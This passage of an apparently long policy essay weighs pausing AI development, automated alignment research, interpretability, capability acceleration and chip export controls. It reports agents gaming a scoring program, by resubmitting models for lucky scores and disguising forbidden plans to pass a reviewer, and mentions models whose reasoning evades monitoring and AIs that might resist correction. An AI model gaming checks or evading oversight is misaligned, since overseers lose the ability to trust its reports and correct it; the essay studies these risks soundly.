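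Safety research can lengthen an agreement to pause, shorten it or prevent it. When both countries must do the same safety research, the pause becomes safer but a race does not, so each has more to lose by cheating. A method that anyone can use in a race has the opposite effect. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. If better research cut all three risks by a tenth, a case Gan did not test, the agreement would fail around month 13 instead of month 18.9. If research halved all three, the agreement could not start, and the countries would race with a 20% risk instead of pausing with a 10% risk. Governments could avoid this by sharing new safety methods only with countries that keep the agreement, but a country that leaves will still know the methods it has already learned.

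## Measurements of how fast safety and capability research are moving

No study has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Most of the results so far depend on that number, including whether a government can promise both a risk cap and a deadline. Researchers have made narrower measurements, such as how well AI agents correct known faults in small models, how well they judge research proposals and how many research tasks they finish without help. Nobody can convert these measurements into a percentage of risk, but they give some idea of whether safety research or capability research is speeding up more.

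### Automated research on known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can retrain a model to remove a known fault, which is a common kind of alignment work. They chose ten faults, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). For each fault, they picked a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters and three to five public benchmarks that measure the fault.

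Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model and showed the score to all five agents. For each benchmark, the program calculated the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method had closed. It averaged these shares so that a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it did not improve. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

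Scores rose for all ten faults. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

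The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each result and try again, while the humans submitted an idea once and never saw how it did. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, so its score probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest.

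The difference in cost is less open to doubt. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, excluding the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Coefficient Giving has more promising projects than people to work on them, and for this kind of work it could now buy AI labour instead.

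Human guidance did not help the agents either. The 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents tended to choose the same direction as one another, and on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one basic approach from the existing literature. Extra agents add less when they repeat each other's work, which is the limit Epoch AI described for research in general. Sharing results seems to reduce this waste. In one run without the shared forum, the agents closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, though a single run is weak evidence.

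A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, but some agents tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewing program by disguising it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from this cheating. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

All of these tests used a strong AI to correct much weaker ones, but developers will eventually need AI to align its own successors. In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was working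 to raise the score on that same audit, and the two models are close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index.

An earlier experiment by Anthropic in 2026 had similar results. Nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weaker baseline and a model trained on correct labels. The total cost was about $18,000.

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. The deception benchmark tests whether a small model says something it knows to be false when pressured. A highly capable system that conceals a long-term plan may need very different treatment, so closing 85% of the gap on the benchmark does not make a catastrophe caused by a deceptive AI 85% less likely. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to show up only when an AI works for days at a time. Each experiment would then take days instead of half an hour, so alignment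 might improve more slowly than capability.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Much safety research has no benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether a project is worth the effort. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can make this judgment. They had an AI write research proposals, which experienced safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred.

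The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Almost every model's score was within two standard deviations of chance.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random will score between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100. Fable 5's result is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, and the scores are too imprecise to rank the models. The test does show that models which do well on other work had not clearly learned to judge safety proposals. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

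People are not very good judges either. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, for pairs that differed by at least two points. A typical choice between two plausible projects is probably harder than the choices in the test.

Poor judgement about which projects to pursue does more harm when projects differ widely in usefulness. Larsen and colleagues thought the best researchers could be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If projects differ anywhere near that much, a million agents working on badly chosen projects may achieve less than a few hundred people who choose well.

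Agents could also reach wrong conclusions that nobody notices. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that helps align the next, stronger AI. Even if it doesn't sabotage the work, its research may look convincing but contain a critical error that both people and other agents miss. The developers would then be confident that the next system is safe when it isn't. Research that failed openly would be better, because they would know they had to wait. The models of when to launch or resume development mostly assume that people know how much risk remains, so undetected errors could lead developers to stop waiting too soon.

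### Reading what happens inside models

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of AI systems, partly to find dangerous intentions that a system does not reveal in its answers. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction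 a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Both teams decided that partial understanding soon would be more useful to them than complete understanding much later, so this is not simply a failure. Anthropic's team needs tools now to investigate cases where the company's models have misbehaved. But long projects, such as reaching full understanding, would benefit most if transformative AI arrived later. A team that expects it in two years has little reason to start a ten-year project, and a long delay might make the original goal worth returning to.

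Lindsey's update also contains evidence that safety methods can stop working as models improve. Developers can often catch a problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Gan allowed for this by assuming that early safety knowledge loses half its value by the end of the takeoff period. Nobody has measured the real rate of loss, but these reports suggest that it isn't zero. Some new safety research therefore goes into replacing old methods, and faster capability progress increases that share.

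### The speed of capability research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how AI is changing capability research. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

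| Length of the task for a person | Finished unaided in March 2026 | Finished unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends on the kind of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These success rates don't directly measure research progress. If all research consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents finished 46% of them instantly while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast as without agents, up from 1.3 times in March. The true effect could be smaller, because researchers hand over only some of their tasks and still have to check the results. It could also be larger, because an agent that fails to finish a task alone may still save a person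 some time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported in September that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

METR has studied pretraining loss, a measure that is closer to the results of research. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about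 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Much of the recent acceleration may be OpenAI catching up, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI is now improving seven times as fast. According to the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips grew. Once it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could use these improvements and chips in quick succession. If so, the rate should fall again. The acceleration would also be a real example of an overhang, since progress on one part of AI development stood still and then jumped. A regulator who halts training but lets research continue could see a similar jump when the halt ends.

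Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. Nearly all of that progress came from training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If loss missed most of the progress before 2026, it may also exaggerate the acceleration since then.

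Two indexes of general capability show no break that matches the one in the loss figures, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this, METR researchers hypothesised that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. METR's other estimate, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, is a more reasonable figure to use until somebody resolves the disagreement.

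OpenAI published its curve because its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to use loss to pace AI development. Each company would promise not to go past a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the same kind of curve for his company. He supports shared measures but warns that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit on loss could encourage companies to push reinforcement learning harder, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

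The other half of Pachocki's rule is harder to measure. Companies can plot loss to three decimal places, but they have no agreed scale for how well they understand and monitor a model. Without one, each company would decide for itself when its safety research had caught up.

### How much faster safety research has to become

AI agents can work on safety as well as on capabilities, as OpenAI stresses when it defends its plan to automate research. Automation therefore brings the deadline closer while it speeds up the work that has to be ready by then. Suppose it multiplies the speed of safety research by a and the speed of capability research by b. If the safety work would take N years at present speeds and dangerous AI is T years away, the work will be ready in time when

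N/a ≤ T/b, or a/b ≥ N/T.

If automation makes safety research a times as fast and capability research b times as fast, the amount of safety work finished before the deadline changes by a factor of a/b. If both become ten times as fast, the field completes the same amount of safety work in a tenth of the time. Automation therefore helps only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research. If the safety work was already going to be late, a small advantage is not enough. In the earlier example of a ten-year job with six years to do it, safety research has to speed up 1.67 times as much as capability research to finish on time.

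Some work will not speed up at all. Researchers may have to watch systems in use for months, and regulators take time to act on the researchers' findings. If two of the ten years go to such work, the condition becomes 2 + 8/a ≤ 6/b. The table shows how much the rest of the work must then speed up.

| Speed of capability research | Time left | Speed of safety research needed if all of it can speed up | Speed needed if two years cannot be shortened |
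|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 years | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 3 years | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2.5 times | 2.4 years | 4.2 times | 20 times |
| 3 times | 2 years | 5 times | Impossible |

Delay is very valuable in the lower rows. If capability research doubles in speed, one extra year reduces the speed-up that safety research needs from eightfold to fourfold. If capability research triples in speed, the task is impossible without the extra year and needs an eightfold speed-up with it. As agents become able to do more of the work, the outcome depends more on the part they can't speed up. Capability research also has slow parts, such as building data centres and waiting for training runs to finish, which limit how large b can become.

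Faster capability research raises risk somewhat less in Gan's hazard model, because a faster takeoff leaves less time for each dangerous system to cause harm. His formulas imply that if both kinds of research went twice as fast, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 65%. If only capability research went twice as fast, the probability would rise to roughly 87%, and safety research would have to become about 1.6 times as fast to keep it at 75%. But if step hazard grows with the square of the pace, safety research would have to become about 2.3 times as fast.

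Half of what Gan's company learns at the usual pace comes from watching its systems in use, and automation may do little for that half. If so, reaching even 1.6 overall would require the research that agents can do to go about 2.2 times as fast. If automation did nothing for safety research, the company could reach the same speed by giving it about 23% of compute instead of 5%. The ratio therefore depends partly on how a company divides its compute and agents. If it uses nearly all its agents to make better AI, capability research will pull ahead, however good those agents are at alignment.

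No study has measured a and b in a comparable way. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that automation could speed up safety research at least as much as capability research when the fault being studied has a good benchmark. The TASTE results give little reason to expect much help yet with work that depends on judging ideas without a score. People still make such judgements in capability research too; OpenAI says its staff decide which ideas to pursue. But a capability researcher who backs the wrong idea usually finds out when the next model performs badly, while a safety researcher may not find out until a system that passed every test does something catastrophic. So automation probably helps capability research more at present.

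### Capability spillover

Safety research can also directly speed up the arrival of transformative AI by making AI more capable. In Kaplan's description of how companies train their models, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to be honest and harmless also teaches it to write code and solve science problems. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on training language models with human feedback, and companies then used that work to turn the models into popular chatbots.

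Automated safety research raises the same concern. Chen and colleagues released the code for their system, and a company could give the agents a coding benchmark instead of one for deception. The fixes the agents found seem easier to separate from capability, since most barely changed the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. However, the tests rejected only methods that made a model worse. They weren't designed to detect improvements, and they didn't cover skills such as coding or planning.

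How much the spillover matters depends on the relative size of the two fields. The sceptics of buying time assumed 300 people in alignment and 30,000 in capabilities. If a year of one safety researcher's work also advances capabilities by as much as a fifth of a year of a capability researcher's work, it brings the deadline forward by 0.2/30,000 of a year, or about three and a half minutes. The 300 safety researchers together lose 0.002 researcher-years of safety work, while the field gains one. That researcher's work would have to advance capabilities by as much as 100 capability researchers do in a year before the field lost more safety work than it gained.

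If total research effort is what matters, ordinary spillover from safety research into capabilities is a small problem while the safety field is small. The main danger is a rare discovery that advances capabilities as much as thousands of researchers would, and nobody can reliably identify such a discovery beforehand. The calculation also doesn't address Soares's objection that extra research cannot make up for lost calendar time.

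Spillover becomes a much bigger problem when a government limits capability research. Under the AI Futures Project's compute shares, the spillover it assumed doubles the effective amount of capability research. Gan's model gives a rough estimate that the takeoff period would then last 28 months instead of 33, so spillover would remove 5 of the 15 months that the rule would otherwise add. Companies would also have a strong reason to choose the safety projects with the most spillover.

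The usual reply to these worries is that useful safety methods often have commercial value too. Business customers object to several of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, such as inventing facts, revealing personal data and obeying instructions hidden in an email. AI companies would work on these faults even if nobody worried about catastrophe, so a safety researcher who solves one first probably doesn't bring forward the arrival of transformative AI by much. Companies are also more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their product.

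Companies would probably have done this research soon anyway, which is a good reason to worry less about spillover but weakens the case for funding the research with charitable or public money. Commercially valuable methods can also still cause harm. For example, a monitor that catches most misbehaviour lets a company give its agents more access and harder jobs, which brings in money for more chips.

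Companies have the least reason to spend on dangers that have not yet caused them to lose customers, such as an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, so outside funders can add more by funding that work. Benchmarks for such dangers are often missing because the failures are rare or have not appeared in weaker models, which leaves automated researchers with little to measure their progress against.

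## Chip controls as evidence on whether arrival can be delayed

American chip policy is the closest thing to a real test of delay. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep its own lead rather than to gain time for safety research. The results still give some evidence of what governments can achieve by limiting compute.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the first full case for using compute to govern AI. It gives four reasons:

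- Large AI projects are easy to detect, because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- A seller can refuse to supply a chip, while data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people.
- Officials can measure computing power and check reports of it.
- A few companies dominate key steps in chip production, such as design, fabrication and the machines that print the smallest circuits.

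A government that controls chips can therefore see who is developing advanced AI and influence who builds it and when.

### Slowing a rival and slowing the frontier

Export controls take compute away from Chinese companies but not from American ones. As long as American companies are ahead, they will build transformative AI on about the same date with or without the controls. That date could come slightly sooner, because a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill will sell American customers the chips it can't sell to China. A cap on large training runs or data centres would slow the leading companies, so it could delay the arrival of transformative AI.

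Export controls can contribute to a delay indirectly. If they widen the American lead from six months to nine, American companies can pause for three more months before a Chinese company catches up. But the companies are not obliged to use the lead for safety, and many supporters of a larger lead want to use it to go faster. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead.

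In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States could safely give up some of its lead. He estimates that it has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, the extra compute might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast. The company could match its rival's research compute with less than 30% of its own and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This works less well if the rival also copies the leader's discoveries.

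Parrack adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. If he is right, pacing would delay transformative AI by less than its opponents fear and its supporters hope.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026) put the compute that China rents abroad at about one million H100-equivalents for 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One H100-equivalent is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

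The US Commerce Department has now restricted these rentals. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), it announced on 16 November that companies need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. The rule took effect three days later. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), it treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and data centres with Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut those customers off. The rule may not last in this form, since Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was divided over chip sales.

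Smuggling is harder to stop. In May 2025, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China, and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

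China still has much less compute than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese companies rent about twelve times as much compute abroad as Huawei has at Horinger.

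The controls have almost certainly reduced China's supply of chips, since Chinese companies would not smuggle them or rent them abroad on this scale if they could buy all they wanted at home. But the leaks are large enough that the experience so far doesn't show what well-enforced controls would do.

### How far China is behind

Most estimates of the American lead compare the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models.

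Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a general index (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Epoch AI used its own capability index to average the gap between open and closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Barry (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and AISI, the British government's AI security institute, tested skill at cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, some of them private. The AI Futures Project and Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gave overall estimates for the United States and China.

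| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack skills, model of June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
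| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AI Futures Project | The two countries overall | 4 to 8 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Leading companies in the two countries | 6 to 9 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from using different tests. AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on narrow hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer attacks. Public benchmarks probably overstate what open models can do, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

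The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap grew because nobody released a better open model in the meantime. An average over many months, like Epoch AI's, avoids this problem.

Some open-weight models are also American. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, further than Kimi. Chinese companies may have better models that they don't release, and so may American ones, as Raschka notes. The strongest private models matter most for deciding how long the leader can safely wait, and outsiders know the least about them.

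None of these estimates isolates the effect of export controls, because that would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them. The gap has at least not grown much under the controls. AISI found that the gap in cyberattack skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found for earlier models. In Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. But the gap might have closed completely if China had been free to buy chips. The gap also depends on how much Chinese companies copy, how fast American ones advance and how much each side can afford to spend.

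The new rule on rentals is too recent to have affected the models in these comparisons. In a commentary on the November restrictions in *AI*, Parekh (2026) gives the example of the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. If Chinese models fall clearly further behind during 2027, that would be better evidence that chip controls work than anything available now, although the wider gap could also be due to American companies restricting the copying of their models at the same time.

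### What a one-year freeze would delay

Without a clean experiment, the effect of limiting compute has to be estimated with a model of AI progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model capability as depending on effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They measure capability by the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. That length doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which means it grew about 3.3-fold a year. Compute grew at nearly the same rate, and they estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year.

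Effective compute therefore grew by 3.3 × 3.5, or about 11.5 times a year. Suppose a government stops training runs from growing for a year but algorithms keep improving as before. Effective compute then grows only 3.5 times. An AI that could complete ten-hour tasks at the start would manage 18-hour tasks at the end, instead of 33-hour ones. Because growth is exponential, the share of a normal year's progress that remains is

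ln 3.5 ÷ ln 11.5 = 0.51.

The freeze loses the other 49%, so a milestone due after the freeze arrives almost six months late. This assumes that after the freeze, training runs grow at their old rate, starting from the size they had during it.

The result changes a lot if the freeze also affects other parts of AI development. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so a freeze that covers experiments as well as training slows algorithmic progress too. In their model, algorithmic progress eventually falls in proportion to the growth of compute, and the delay approaches a full year.

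| What happens during the freeze and after it | Delay of a later milestone |
|---|---|
| Only training runs stop growing | 6 months |
| Only training runs stop growing, and AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic progress | 4 months |
| All research compute stops growing, and algorithms slow in proportion | Up to 12 months |
| Only training runs stop growing, and companies use all the chips they have saved up as soon as the freeze ends | Almost none |

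A cap on training runs is easier to accept because companies can keep buying chips for customers and experiments, but those chips can undo the delay. Freezing the total supply of chips would delay AI for longer and leave no stockpile, but it would burden everyone who uses AI much more.

These are rough calculations from limited evidence. Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, and the length of tasks they could complete rose with compute roughly as predicted. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this result decisive. Their model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. A freeze would cause the least delay if they could.

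A lasting slowdown in compute growth could delay AI far more than a short freeze. Using OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues projected that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown. The most distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Since 2025, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled faster than the seven-month trend they used, so the projected dates are probably too late.

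The same figures give a rough idea of how far export controls could set back a follower. If controls halve a Chinese company's compute and it can still use the latest algorithms, it falls behind by about three and a half months. If it has to discover its own algorithms with half the experiments, it could eventually fall behind by about seven months. Parrack's compute ratio of 3.5 to 1 between the leading American and Chinese companies would put the Chinese company about six months behind with the same algorithms, which is close to most of the measured gaps. But American companies also have more revenue to spend on chips, so the controls account for only part of those six months.

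If a follower uses the leader's algorithms, export controls that limit only its compute would have to leave it with less than a hundredth of the leader's compute to keep it two years behind. No evidence suggests that they can do that. They would probably add only months to the time the leader could pause.

### Ways around a limit on chips

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold each year, a system that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 8,000 in two years and about 2,300 in three. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to block the same capability, and inspectors would have to watch many more places. Chip requirements may fall more slowly if, as one reader of *AI 2040* argued, most algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute.

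A follower can also copy a model by training its own model on the original's outputs, which researchers call distillation. This takes far less compute than making the same advances independently. Parekh lists smuggled chips, rented chips and model outputs as the three American supplies that kept Chinese companies close behind, and reports that Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three in November.

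Copying makes export controls less effective but makes a slowdown by the leader more effective. The AI Futures Project thinks that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies paused, Chinese ones would soon have less to copy. This is why the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up with the United States, even though it is only four to eight months behind.

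A spy could erase the lead in a day by stealing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and a state that steals them gets the result of the training without needing the chips that produced it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can take the weights or copy the algorithms, and he thinks AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against such a state. He would use a slower pace partly to improve security. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and with a ninth of the leader's compute it could run far fewer copies. A compute advantage therefore keeps some military and economic value after a theft, but it no longer guarantees that the leader can wait.

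Making chips domestically is the slowest way around the controls. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, since export controls also restrict the manufacturing equipment it needs. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

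Even so, the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds in the 2030s, fewer of the world's chips will pass through companies that the United States can regulate. An international cap on compute would then depend even more on China's consent. This matters little for a short pause soon, but it counts against relying on export controls for a long one.

### Limits on data centres

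A limit on data centre construction would slow the leading companies as well as their rivals, but only if it covered a large area. Singapore, for example, stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much land and electricity, and developers built in neighbouring Malaysia instead. Local limits like this mainly change where the chips go. A national limit in the United States could do more, since the country receives 72% of new AI compute, but some of the construction would still move abroad unless export rules also restricted the chips sent there.

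The effect of a limit also depends on what it restricts. According to Cottier and Bye, Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips perform about 2.5 times as well as an H100, so a company barred from constructing new buildings can still add computing power by replacing old chips. A limit on electricity would be tighter, but computing power could still grow because new chips also do more work per watt. Only a direct limit on computing power would hold the total constant.

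A limit on new data centres would also take time to have an effect. Those already under construction would presumably go ahead, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a ban on starting new data centres would come too late to affect most of the compute used to make it. The ban would have a much larger effect if transformative AI arrives later. A limit on data centres also reduces the compute available for safety research, unless the government reserves a share for it.

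### Checking that a cap holds

A cap on compute requires knowing where the chips are and what they are doing. Satellites help with the first. For the Horinger estimate, Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and estimated the electricity supply from that. They left out one part of the site because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Blurred fans in one image and water vapour in another suggested that buildings were in use.

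They then used Huawei's sales figures to guess which chips were inside, which gave a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be almost four times the lowest estimate. Satellites can reveal an undeclared giant data centre, but they therefore can't confirm that a declared one stays within its limit, so inspectors have to go inside to check.

Smuggling exposes another weakness, because a crate of chips passing through Southeast Asia is much harder to spot than a data centre. The American government evidently lost track of many such chips. An inspection system would have to record the location of chips from the factory onwards and find the ones already missing. The AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to start preventing it before they negotiate anything.

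Finding out what chips are doing is easier inside one country than between rival countries. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside American companies, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties would be enough in the United States. Companies could also use cryptographic proofs and secure areas of their chips to show which programs they had run without revealing the contents. A company would have to physically tamper with its own data centre to defeat these methods, which the group considers unlikely.

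A government could tamper with its own hardware much more easily, so an agreement between the United States and China would need physical devices too. One proposal is to use network taps, which monitor the data travelling between machines. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the traffic should look different from that of a finished model answering customers. Another proposal is to rebuild data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones.

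The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop these tools quickly, because an agreement reached without them would be much more disruptive. If neither country could check what the other's chips were doing, each might have to switch off most of its own. Customers would then lose their AI services, and safety researchers would lose much of the compute they need to make the delay worthwhile.

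## Campaigns, company pledges, laws and surveys on slowing AI

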